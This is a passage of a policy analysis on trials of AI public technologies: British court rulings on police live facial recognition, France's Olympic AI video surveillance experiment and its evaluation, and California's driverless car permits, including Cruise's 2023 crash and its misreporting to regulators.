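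Bridges was not on any watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. The police could not check whether they had scanned him, because the software deletes unmatched faces at once, but they accepted his account so that the case could go ahead. Both sides wanted early guidance from the courts before forces adopted the technology nationally. In September 2019 the High Court dismissed the whole claim. Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three in August 2020.

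| Ground of appeal | High Court, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules too vague about who and where | Rules sufficient | Succeeded |
| Use disproportionate | Use proportionate | Failed |
| Inadequate data protection impact assessment | Assessment adequate | Succeeded |
| Inadequate policy document for sensitive data | Left open | Failed |
| No proper check for bias | Duty met | Succeeded |

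### Who was on the list and where the cameras went

Bridges's first ground was that the rules were not foreseeable. Foreseeability requires rules that limit officials' choices, so that the use of a power does not depend solely on the will of whoever holds it. People need not be able to predict when a camera will scan them. A published local police policy can supply the necessary rules, even if it does not answer every question in advance.

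The more intrusive a power is, the more precise the rules must be. The judges placed facial recognition between ordinary police photography and the retention of fingerprints and DNA in intrusiveness. The technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

South Wales Police failed this test on two points. One of its documents allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested an officer. The force's barrister also could find no rule on where the cameras could go. The closest he came was a passage in which the force said it had deployed the technology at every type of event because it was testing it. The judges replied that this described past deployments without limiting where the police could use the cameras.

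That passage shows how testing can conflict with foreseeability, since a tester has good reason to try a system in many places. But the force could have satisfied both aims, and improved the trial, by publishing a protocol that named the kinds of site, the reason for choosing each, and the people it would look for there.

### Whether small intrusions add up

British courts decide whether an interference with a right is proportionate by asking whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. On appeal, Bridges's lawyers argued only about the fair balance.

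The High Court had found the balance fair. The police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a limited area, and nobody had been wrongly arrested. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court had weighed only the effect on him and should have considered the effect on everyone the cameras scanned.

The Court of Appeal held that the effect on Bridges was what mattered, because he had complained about what two particular deployments did to him. The judges accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider everyone affected. They also held that a negligible intrusion on one person does not become weightier because other people suffer it too. The balancing exercise "is not a mathematical one", they wrote, and calls for judgement.

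This reasoning has some merit, since a new traffic light that delays ten thousand drivers by a second each has not seriously harmed any of them. But the High Court had counted the arrests from the whole operation as the benefit and only one man's momentary scan as the harm. By that method, the balance would be the same whether a force scanned five hundred people or five million to make the same arrests.

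The method also leaves out harms that do grow with scale. More scans mean more false alerts, and an officer who stops the wrong person intrudes on them far more than a scan does. People may also behave differently in a city where they expect cameras to check them everywhere, even if each check is trivial.

The judges said they did not need to decide proportionality because they had already found the trials unlawful for lack of clear rules. Their remarks on it still carry weight, but a future court could depart from them more easily, especially in a case about a general policy.

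### The impact assessment and the check for bias

Before processing data in a way that puts people's rights at high risk, a police force must carry out a data protection impact assessment, in which it identifies the risks and explains how it will reduce them. South Wales Police had written one, and the judges thought some of the criticism of it unfair. In it, the force acknowledged that the public might find the technology intrusive and stated openly that it meant to scan as many people as possible. But the force had wrongly assumed that its use of the technology complied with Article 8, so it had not dealt with the risks of leaving officers so much discretion. The judges upheld this ground of appeal because they had upheld the first.

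The ground about the policy document failed mainly because both deployments took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, also considered the force's later document just about adequate.

The judges' finding on equality matters more for pilots. Public bodies in Britain must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, a requirement known as the public sector equality duty. The duty concerns how they reach a decision, so Bridges only had to show that the police had not properly tried to find out whether the software was biased.

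The force relied on a review by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from the year to June 2018. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 false. White people made up 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones, and Edgell saw no sign of bias.

The judges pointed out that he didn't know who had walked past the cameras. His figures would suggest that white people were more likely than others to set off a false alert if the crowd was 90 per cent white, but less likely if it was 99.5 per cent white. Only about three people who weren't white had set off false alerts, too few to support a conclusion either way. His figures for women should have prompted more questions, since 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent for men. Many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlists whose faces the software matched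 too easily.

The police argued that they could not know the make-up of the crowd because they deleted the data to protect people's privacy, and that an officer checked each alert before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted that the data was gone but said that the force still had to test the software for bias, and that officers also make mistakes in identifying people. NEC had declined to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software without the crowd data or NEC's training data, by sending volunteers whose identities it knew past the cameras.

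### Whether a trial has lighter duties

The High Court had made two allowances for the trial. In judging whether the rules were clear enough, it took into account that the force might improve its policies as the trial went on. It also held that the equality duty required the force, "in the context of a trial process", to review events along the way.

The Court of Appeal rejected both allowances. The judges held that an interference is either in accordance with the law or not, even when the police are trying out a new technology. The equality duty is also the same for a trial as for anything else. If anything, they thought it "all the more important" for a public body to gather information about bias before or during a trial.

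Calling the deployments a trial did not reduce any of the force's legal duties. Keeping a trial short and small can still help, because the High Court counted the short duration and small area of the two deployments in the police's favour when it weighed proportionality, but an ordinary operation of the same length and area would have had the same advantage.

Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The practical consequences were limited. The judges granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was enough. By then the trials had been running for three years, and the Met had already moved from trials to operational use. But the ruling gave other forces a clear idea of what to document.

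### Thompson and Carlo against the Met

On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, whom the police were looking for. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a claim together. Carlo had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the Met had announced that it would use the cameras there.

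Before the hearing, the Met asked the court to pause the case while it carried out a policy review it had already decided on. It published a new policy on 11 September 2024 and later settled Thompson's claim about the old one, so the court considered only the new policy. It dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

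The policy allows the police to use live facial recognition in three "use cases". They may deploy it at a hotspot for crime or missing people. They may use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport, or a public event where they have intelligence of a threat, such as the Notting Hill Carnival. They may also use it in places where specific intelligence suggests someone they are looking for is likely to be.

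The argument was mostly about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on how many crimes happened there over three years, how harmful they were and how many days they happened on, and adjusts the score to account for neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Officers can put cameras in a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it.

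This is a relative measure, so even the safest part of London has hotspots. Martin Utley, a mathematician the claimants instructed, first estimated that the police could place cameras across 85 per cent of London, and later reached 62 per cent by looking only at roads and paths. The Met's own estimate was 7.6 per cent. Much of the gap is probably because the Met calculated the usable parts of hotspots as a share of all London, including the rivers and back gardens where it could never put a camera. Utley's second figure is a better guide to how much of someone's walk to work the cameras could cover.

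The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because the size of the area did not help them decide whether the rules were clear. Whether a policy covered most of London or only a small area, it could be lawful or unlawful. This follows from what foreseeability means. If a rule required the police to scan every face in every street at all hours, everyone could foresee its effects, so any objection to it would have to be about necessity.

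### Why the judges found the policy foreseeable

The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found that the reasons for a deployment, its location and the people on the watchlist were linked. For a crime hotspot, the officer applying to use the cameras must identify the main types of offence committed there, and an authorising officer must approve the selection. Local suspects go on the watchlist only if their suspected offence is one of those types or a serious crime. The authorising officer must also judge each deployment proportionate. The judges contrasted these rules with the stop-and-search powers that the European Court of Human Rights condemned in 2010, which let an officer stop someone on a hunch.

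Dan Squires, the claimants' barrister, who had also represented Bridges, objected that letting officers identify a hotspot from "operational experience" was too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the Met's knowledge as an organisation, applied to the specific question of whether crime in an area was in the top quarter.

He also objected that the police could put someone from south-west London on a watchlist for a deployment in the north-east. The Met accepted that some categories, such as people wanted by the courts, needed no connection with the place. The judges answered that adding these names made no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, as long as the list could help to find somebody. That isn't quite right, because the National Physical Laboratory estimates that the judges had cited show that a longer list produces more false alerts. The effect may be small with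 the Met's present settings, but it isn't zero.

Squires had listed the safeguards missing from the policy in the earlier case but did not do so in this one, and the judges thought this significant. Their decision on foreseeability looks right, because the Met had written down who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, which South Wales Police had not.

### What nobody argued

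The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use facial recognition and made no argument about proportionality, so the judges did not decide whether the Met's use was necessary. They also did not rule on whether any particular deployment was justified, and said that whether this was an effective style of policing was not a question for the court.

The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, because doing so would involve "speculation" about future consequences. The Met had already installed some in Croydon. Two months later, the Met announced that it would expand live facial recognition to the West End and Soho, and Big Brother Watch demanded that it halt until Parliament had legislated (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026).

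Discrimination received little attention. Squires suggested that the policy might lead the police to deploy facial recognition more often in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, which had been one of Bridges's successful grounds.

William Page, a law lecturer writing on the legal blog Inforrm, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the narrow claim left the legality of the Met's practice only partly examined, while the result would strengthen the case for wider use. He referred readers to Daragh Murray on the question of necessity, which the ruling did not address. Murray's study with Fussey found that the Met had not shown its original trials to be necessary. The judges can hardly be blamed for leaving the question out, since a court normally decides the case the parties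 bring.

The Met said it chose locations because of crime, not because they were crowded. Lindsey Chiswick, the senior official responsible for the technology, compared a shopping centre where 97 faces a minute passed the cameras with a site in south London where fewer than nine did. Both were crime hotspots, while many busy places, such as Tower Bridge, were not. The Met also counted only 12 false alerts in the first nine months of 2025, probably in part because it had raised the software's matching threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024.

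### The appeal and the promised law

Thompson said after the ruling that he would seek an appeal, and his supporters began raising money for it. Big Brother Watch argued in *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* that the definition of a hotspot was so broad that the police could use the cameras across most of the city. The group also said that the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025.

The Home Office's consultation on a new law closed in February 2026. By April the government had promised to put a legal framework before Parliament. Big Brother Watch welcomed this but was alarmed that ministers were also committed to a five-fold increase in the technology. In June campaigners were still waiting for legislation. If the expansion comes first, Parliament will be regulating a system that many police forces already depend on.

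In November 2026 the Met began another trial, testing handheld facial recognition with 100 officers. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the trial for allowing scans without people's consent. The policy the judges approved covers a dedicated system of cameras and watchlists, so their ruling does not settle whether the rules for the phones are clear enough. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling, the Met must still have clear rules and check the app for bias, even though it calls this a trial.

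### A clear policy without evidence of need

A police force could publish a short policy that allows live facial recognition only at the entrance to the town's railway station, on Friday and Saturday evenings. The watchlist would hold 300 people, all wanted by the courts for violent offences. A superintendent would have to approve each session in writing, and the software would delete unmatched faces immediately. Anyone could read the policy and know when the police might scan them and whom the police are looking for. This policy would probably pass the foreseeability test more easily than the Met's.

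In a hypothetical six-month pilot, cameras scan 400,000 faces and the police make 40 arrests. At a similar station nearby, the same number of officers make 36 arrests using printed photographs of a similar group of wanted people. If the comparison is fair, the cameras added four arrests, or one for every 100,000 faces scanned. If the officers with photographs had made only five arrests, the cameras would have added 35, or about one for every 11,000 faces. The policy is equally foreseeable in both cases, but the argument that the cameras are necessary is much stronger in the second.

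A pilot would need several kinds of evidence to answer the courts' four questions. The force should record what each arrested person was wanted for, because a serious aim does little to justify a system that mostly catches people for minor offences. It should use volunteers to measure how often the software recognises people who are on the list. It should also compare the software with less intrusive methods, such as officers with photographs or visits to wanted people's last known addresses. To judge the final balance, it should count the people it scanned and those it wrongly stopped, and find out whether anyone had begun to avoid the station.

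A force can't have all of this before a pilot starts. The Court of Appeal thought that expected benefits might well count in the balance, so a short pilot could begin with a reasoned forecast and a plan for testing it. Each time the force extends the pilot, the forecast becomes a weaker justification, because the force should have results by then.

British courts have not yet demanded this much. In Bridges's case, the High Court found two deployments proportionate based on two arrests and one correct identification that led to no action. For the same reasons, it held that they also met the stricter test in data protection law, which requires the use of sensitive data to be "strictly necessary". When the Information Commissioner tried to reopen that point, the Court of Appeal ruled it outside the scope of the appeal.

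The figures before the court in 2026 would not have settled the matter either, because nobody had worked out how many of the people identified with the cameras the police would have found without them. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, studied 130 of the Met's deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. According to Holgate and Farbey, the cameras scanned about 1.7 million people, or some 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist held 15,537 names, and the police identified an average of 0.06 per cent of the people on it, or about nine per deployment.

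The Met's own policy already requires the officer who authorises a deployment to consider how effective the cameras are compared with the alternatives. That officer knows how many arrests were made with the cameras on, but has no comparable figure for the same officers working without them. Police may object that a controlled comparison, which would provide that figure, is too much to ask of a busy force, and a court would probably allow them some room for judgement.

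## France's experiment with AI video surveillance at the Olympics

In 2024, French police and transport companies tested software that scans security camera footage for signs of danger, such as an abandoned bag or a person on the railway tracks. Article 10 of France's law on the 2024 Olympics, *Loi n° 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (Journal officiel, 2023), authorised the trial, fixed its end date and provided for an official evaluation committee. London's facial recognition trials had no such statute, fixed end date or official committee.

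### What the law allowed

The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras but only a few dozen people to watch them. The software analyses the video live and sends an operator an alert with the camera and the type of event. The operator looks at the footage and decides whether to send anyone.

A decree of August 2023 listed eight types of event that the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding, people or vehicles going the wrong way, and intrusions into restricted areas. The law banned facial recognition and any other biometric identification. It permitted use of the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on transport serving those events. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use,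 for a month at most. The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025, and the government had to give Parliament an evaluation three months before that.

More than sixty deputies challenged the law. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the article in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), on the understanding that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply. Rules this specific would probably have satisfied the objection that defeated South Wales Police, whose documents let officers decide where the cameras went, but they were not evidence that anyone needed the software.

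### The evaluation committee

The government appointed the committee's chair, Christian Vigouroux, by decree in November 2023, and the interior minister appointed the other members in June 2024. Thirteen seats went to independent members: four parliamentarians, two data protection experts chosen by the head of the CNIL (the French data protection authority), two technology experts, four civil liberties specialists, and the mayor of a town that took no part in the experiment. The other ten went to the police, the transport companies and other interested public bodies. The ministry official who chaired the group running the experiment held one of these ten seats. The system's users therefore helped to evaluate their own trial, although only the independent members judged how well the trial had informed the public.

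The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) openly acknowledges the limits of its evidence. The committee began work after the ministry had chosen the software, and settled its evaluation plan on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony and three months after the first live use. Nearly all its evidence concerned a single Wintics product used by the Paris police, SNCF and the metro operator RATP. Cannes, the only town to join, used a rival product from Videtics.

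Each operator devised its own measures and supplied its own figures. The Paris police produced no statistics for the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet used to the software.

The biggest gap in the evaluation was in measuring missed events. To count them, someone has to watch the same footage as the software or stage events to see whether the software detects them. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave bags or walk into restricted areas on purpose. RATP decided against testing the detection of crowd surges with its own employees in a closed station because it was unsure whether the law allowed it. The legal restriction was meant to protect the public, who would not have been involved in the test.

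### Results by type of detection

By the end of December 2024, operators had used the software at 33 events. At its largest, the experiment covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. The ministry's contracts had cost about €880,000, and the transport companies and Cannes had to repay their share.

| Detection | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
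| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |

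The software was best at detecting intrusions, wrong-way movement and overcrowding, but some of the low error rates reflect the settings. Operators often set a high threshold for overcrowding so that staff would not get too many alerts. For crowd surges, RATP set the required speed so high that it got no alerts during the Olympics. Nobody had counted the events the software missed at these settings.

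The software had far more trouble with abandoned objects. SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, of which 102 were for real unattended objects. Of those, 81 were cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The software also mistook benches, puddles and people sitting still, notably homeless people, for luggage.

The software misidentified illuminated signs and car headlights as fires. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after the set-up phase, and in Cannes the software misidentified a pavement as a person on the ground. Only Cannes tried to detect weapons. At the film festival in May 2024, people set off alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose. By the Christmas market, after the town had chosen better-placed cameras and adjusted the settings, the software could detect soldiers' guns. It also detected a blunt katana won at a fairground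 stall, which was the only alert in Cannes that led officers to go and look.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

During the Olympics, RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts and passed 14 of them to its security control room. Many correct alerts are of no use because the software flags even maintenance workers on the tracks as intruders. The station was also full of staff who could see for themselves what was happening. The number of correct alerts therefore measures the software's functional performance rather than its operational effectiveness.

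The Comité d'évaluation wrote that extremely few interventions resulted from the software alone. SNCF reported seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. The committee credited the Paris police with one, while the police reported that 55 detections during the Paralympics had prompted their command room to act. RATP claimed 62 interventions based directly on alerts, but the committee wrote that RATP had referred 62 cases to its control room and that only some had led to an intervention.

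A handful of interventions could still be worth the money. SNCF described a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a train's power car. Spotting that person may have saved a life, but it's impossible to know whether staff would have noticed anyway.

The Olympics were a poor place to test whether the software was useful. Parliament had justified the experiment by the exceptional risks of the Games, but those risks also brought in so many police, soldiers and volunteers that the software could add little. The committee saw a camera pointed at a side entrance that police officers were already guarding. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where it monitored a large uninhabited island that patrols could not cover continuously. Even there, branches, animals and insects triggered false alerts. One police officer told the committee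 that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present".

The public knew little about the experiment. In a poll for the committee, 61 per cent of respondents had heard of it, but only one in five said they knew precisely what it was. Operators put up posters, but committee members found many of them too small to notice. Only 32 people visited SNCF's web page about the experiment during the Olympics. On 25 July the police prefect signed the authorisation for the start of the Games, but it was not published until five days later, which made it harder for anyone to challenge it in court in time.

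The committee found no breach of the law and no discriminatory use. It concluded that the trial was too limited to support a general judgement on AI in video surveillance, and it left politicians to decide whether to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent.

### Three attempts to keep it going

Support for wider use came well before the evaluation report. In June 2023, before the experiment had started, the Senate passed a bill in which some members had proposed making such software generally available. On 25 September 2024, less than three weeks after the Paralympics, the Paris police prefect told deputies that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it. The evaluation committee, on which he or his representative had a seat, did not report for another four months.

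The report appeared in January 2025. The deputy Bouloux writes in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale* that the government then used a bill on transport security to extend the experiment to 2027. Deputies gave final approval to the bill, *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), on 18 March, thirteen days before the experiment was due to expire.

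On 24 April, after the experiment had expired, the constitutional judges struck out its extension. The French constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link with the bill. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains that the judges found no such link between the experiment and the transport bill. They did not rule on whether the software worked or whether France needed it. The rest of the bill became law four days later as *Loi n° 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025).

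The next attempt was Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) described the article as a renewal for two more years and proposed deleting it. The law committee of the lower house rejected the amendment in December 2025. The full house debated the article later that month, and the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) records further amendments against it.

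Under the bill, the renewed experiment would cover late 2026 but end in 2027, more than two years before the Games. Opponents on both left and right noticed the mismatch. Green deputies wanted to move the experiment to the winter of the Games, and Guitton, Bordes and colleagues proposed in *Amendement n° CL44* to confine it to seventeen days in February 2030. But there is a reasonable case for an earlier trial, because organisers need to know whether the software works before they plan around it. One speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee said that in 2028 Parliament would have to pass a new law based on the results, or give up the technology if nobody had shown that it was useful.

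### Whether the findings mattered

The case for renewal was that the first trial had been too short and had covered too few events to settle whether the technology was worth using. The evidence supports this. The operators had about four months for initial tests before the Olympics, and the law let them use the software only around particular events, often for a few days at a time. A Sénat report also concluded that the experiment had not really allowed anyone to assess the technology's value.

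But advocates of continuing the trial interpreted its results in opposite ways. Some argued that it had proved too little and should therefore continue. In another bill before the Assemblée nationale, deputies wrote that the software had been a success in 2024 and had demonstrated its effectiveness, although the committee had not found this. If both a success and an inconclusive result justify continuing, only a clear failure could have stopped the experiment, and Parliament had never defined what would count as a failure.

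The findings shaped the argument, but there is little sign that they determined the outcome. An extension designed around them would have dropped the detection of fires and falls, or returned both to laboratory testing. It would have explicitly permitted staged tests in closed stations and required operators to count what the software missed. It would also have included ordinary days at ordinary stations, since the Olympics had shown how little the software adds when police are everywhere. That last change would expose many more people to the software, so it would need a stronger justification than a sporting event does.

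### The objections of La Quadrature du Net and the CNIL

La Quadrature du Net (2023) opposed the experiment before Parliament had voted on it, arguing that the bill used the label "experiment" to legalise the technology. In June 2024 the group told the committee that the Games were a pretext and that the authorities already planned to make the system permanent. It feared that each accepted use would lead to a more intrusive one, and eventually to facial recognition. It also argued that data about people's silhouettes could count as biometric.

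The charge of pretext has some basis. Several cities had bought such software before 2023, including Nice, which had tried facial recognition at its carnival in 2019. The Sénat acknowledges that the law gave a framework to existing practices of uncertain legality. The government's plan for the legacy of the Games already included using security technology at later events. But the law also restricted what operators could do. RATP and SNCF cancelled tests planned under a European research programme because the software could trace a bag's owner by the colour of their clothes.

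Requests from staff who had worked with the system for less than a year support the worry about a ratchet. RATP asked for permanent authorisation in some places, the detection of fights, and the ability to follow individuals without biometrics. SNCF's video operators wanted to search for people automatically in real time. Neither company had used the software in these ways, and Parliament could refuse to allow it.

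The CNIL's position was more qualified. It said in 2022 that software looking for suspicious behaviour changed the degree and nature of surveillance, and that only a specific law could authorise the police to use it. The law was passed, but the CNIL warned that even an experimental deployment would be a turning point. In 2019, writing about facial recognition, it had said that experiments should not have the aim or the effect of getting people used to intrusive surveillance. An evaluation of error rates cannot detect whether people are getting used to it. In the committee's poll, 81 per cent of people favoured cameras that detect risky situations without identifying anyone, while 62 per cent thought that AI would make general surveillance commonplace.

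### What an expiry date is worth

Because the French experiment had an expiry date, its supporters needed Parliament to renew it, whereas London's police could keep using their cameras unless somebody stopped them. When permission lapsed in 2025, the supporters had to return with a new bill and defend it in public, after a critical report had already been published.

An end date offers little protection, though, because the legislature that sets it can change it with one amendment. Parliament had already voted for the extension when the judges struck it out, and putting it in a more suitable bill would have avoided their objection. The deputy Léo Walter had foreseen this problem. In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), he said he was used to seeing experiments in schools become general policy without systematic evaluation, and proposed that this one end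 on 1 January 2025.

An earlier end date might have made matters worse, because the evaluators had only about nine months and their report was due before the last tests had taken place. A short trial limits how long the public is under surveillance, but it also tends to produce weak evidence, which then justifies an extension. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, had suggested a longer experiment. It had also relied on the limits in time and place when it found no constitutional objection, and each renewal weakens that argument.

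Parliament could have attached conditions to the date. Suppose the law had said that permission for each type of detection would lapse unless fewer than a third of its alerts were false and the software caught eight out of ten staged events. On RATP's figures, abandoned-object detection would have failed the first condition and intrusion detection would have passed it. Nobody could have known whether intrusion detection met the second condition without staging tests, so any operator that wanted to keep the software would have had a strong reason to stage them. A later majority could still have repealed the conditions, but it would have had to explain why it wanted to keep software that had failed them.

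## Driverless car permits in California

French law set an end date for the video surveillance experiment but no standard for judging whether it had succeeded. California's rules for driverless cars are nearly the opposite. A company must get a series of permits, each with written conditions, but it can keep the last one indefinitely unless regulators intervene.

### Three permits to drive

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment as a commercial service. In the first stage, an employee or contractor sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. In the second, the seat may be empty, but the company must monitor the car remotely. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

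The California DMV revised its rules in 2025 and 2026. Companies must now complete a minimum number of test miles at each stage, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Stage | Test miles required first | Matching passenger permit | Fares allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | Drivered pilot | No |
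| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a driver | Driverless pilot | No |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Driverless deployment | Yes |

These figures are for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage.

Before testing on public roads, a company must try its cars under controlled conditions and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. To remove the driver, it must also give the DMV a record of its test miles, system failures, collisions and hard braking. To deploy the cars, it must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe. The DMV then decides whether it agrees, and may consult outside experts. The rules do not define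 "unreasonable risk", as the law blog Inside Global Tech points out, which leaves much to the DMV's judgement.

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it operates its cars on a new type of road, in a new area, or at more than 15 miles per hour above the approved speed. It also has to drive another 25,000 test miles. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date.

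In an April 2025 draft, the California DMV also changed its definition of "deployment". Under the older definition, a company deployed a car if members of the public operated it, or if the company sold it, leased it or charged for rides. The draft instead defines deployment as operation outside an authorised testing programme. This makes a car's legal status easy to check, but a large fleet on a testing permit still counts as testing, however many people it affects.

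### Permits to carry passengers

The CPUC started its passenger pilots in 2018 and authorised paid services in 2020. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a pilot requires a DMV testing permit and its rides must be free, while a paid service requires a DMV deployment permit. "Pilot" therefore has a fixed legal meaning in California, which it never had in London. Because a pilot earns no money, a company has little to gain from prolonging it and a strong reason to leave it early.

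Companies did not always have to achieve a particular result to leave the pilot stage. In February 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, moved from free to paid rides with a safety driver on board. CPUC (2022) explained that a company could ask to convert a pilot permit if it was in good standing and held a DMV deployment permit. For driverless services, a company must also submit a plan for protecting its passengers. CPUC staff analyse the application and draft a resolution for the commissioners to vote on.

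### What 50,000 miles can show

The mileage minimum is a stage gate, but it is easy to pass. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would meet it in 50 days.

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. In 50,000 miles they would average 0.2 injury crashes. A driverless car three times as dangerous would average 0.6, and would still have a 55 per cent chance of having none. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have about a 14 per cent chance of having none. Deaths are much rarer than injury crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

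No regulator could demand that much driving before deployment, because a company could hardly drive so far without already running a large fleet. The mileage can still reveal a car that brakes hard every few miles or keeps getting stuck. For rarer problems, the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after deployment.

### Cruise and the vote of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies and fire department had objected. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said driverless cars had interfered with her crews 55 times that year. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour. He said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their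 potential to make roads safer.

In April 2023 Cruise had published its own comparison, which reported 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That was far too few miles to show much about serious injuries. The comparison also did not address the fire department's complaint, since a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

The commissioners' vote decided less than it seemed to, because Cruise already had permission to give free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours and to charge for them late at night in some areas. Refusing the new permit would have cost the company money and probably slowed its growth, but the cars could have stayed on the streets, where they pose the same danger to pedestrians whether or not passengers pay.

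A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and the company agreed.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which pulling over might have been sensible.

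Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and other agencies the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, but nobody told the officials. Staff meant to show the car's video without explaining it, but in several meetings a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it properly. The DMV said it had seen only the first part, up to the car's initial stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The DMV got a full copy on 13 October.

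Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. That finding calls for some caution because the firm was working for Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, leaving out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's driverless passenger permit.

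Test driving, at any plausible mileage, would probably not have revealed how the car would behave with a person trapped beneath it. The safety case now required might have helped, because in it a company must explain how it looks for unknown dangers. The more avoidable failure was that regulators relied on Cruise's own account of the crash.

The permits did let the DMV act quickly once it knew. It took Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the crash without going to court, whereas Edward Bridges had needed almost two years to get a ruling against South Wales Police. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so it could go back to the first stage. It resumed testing with drivers in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

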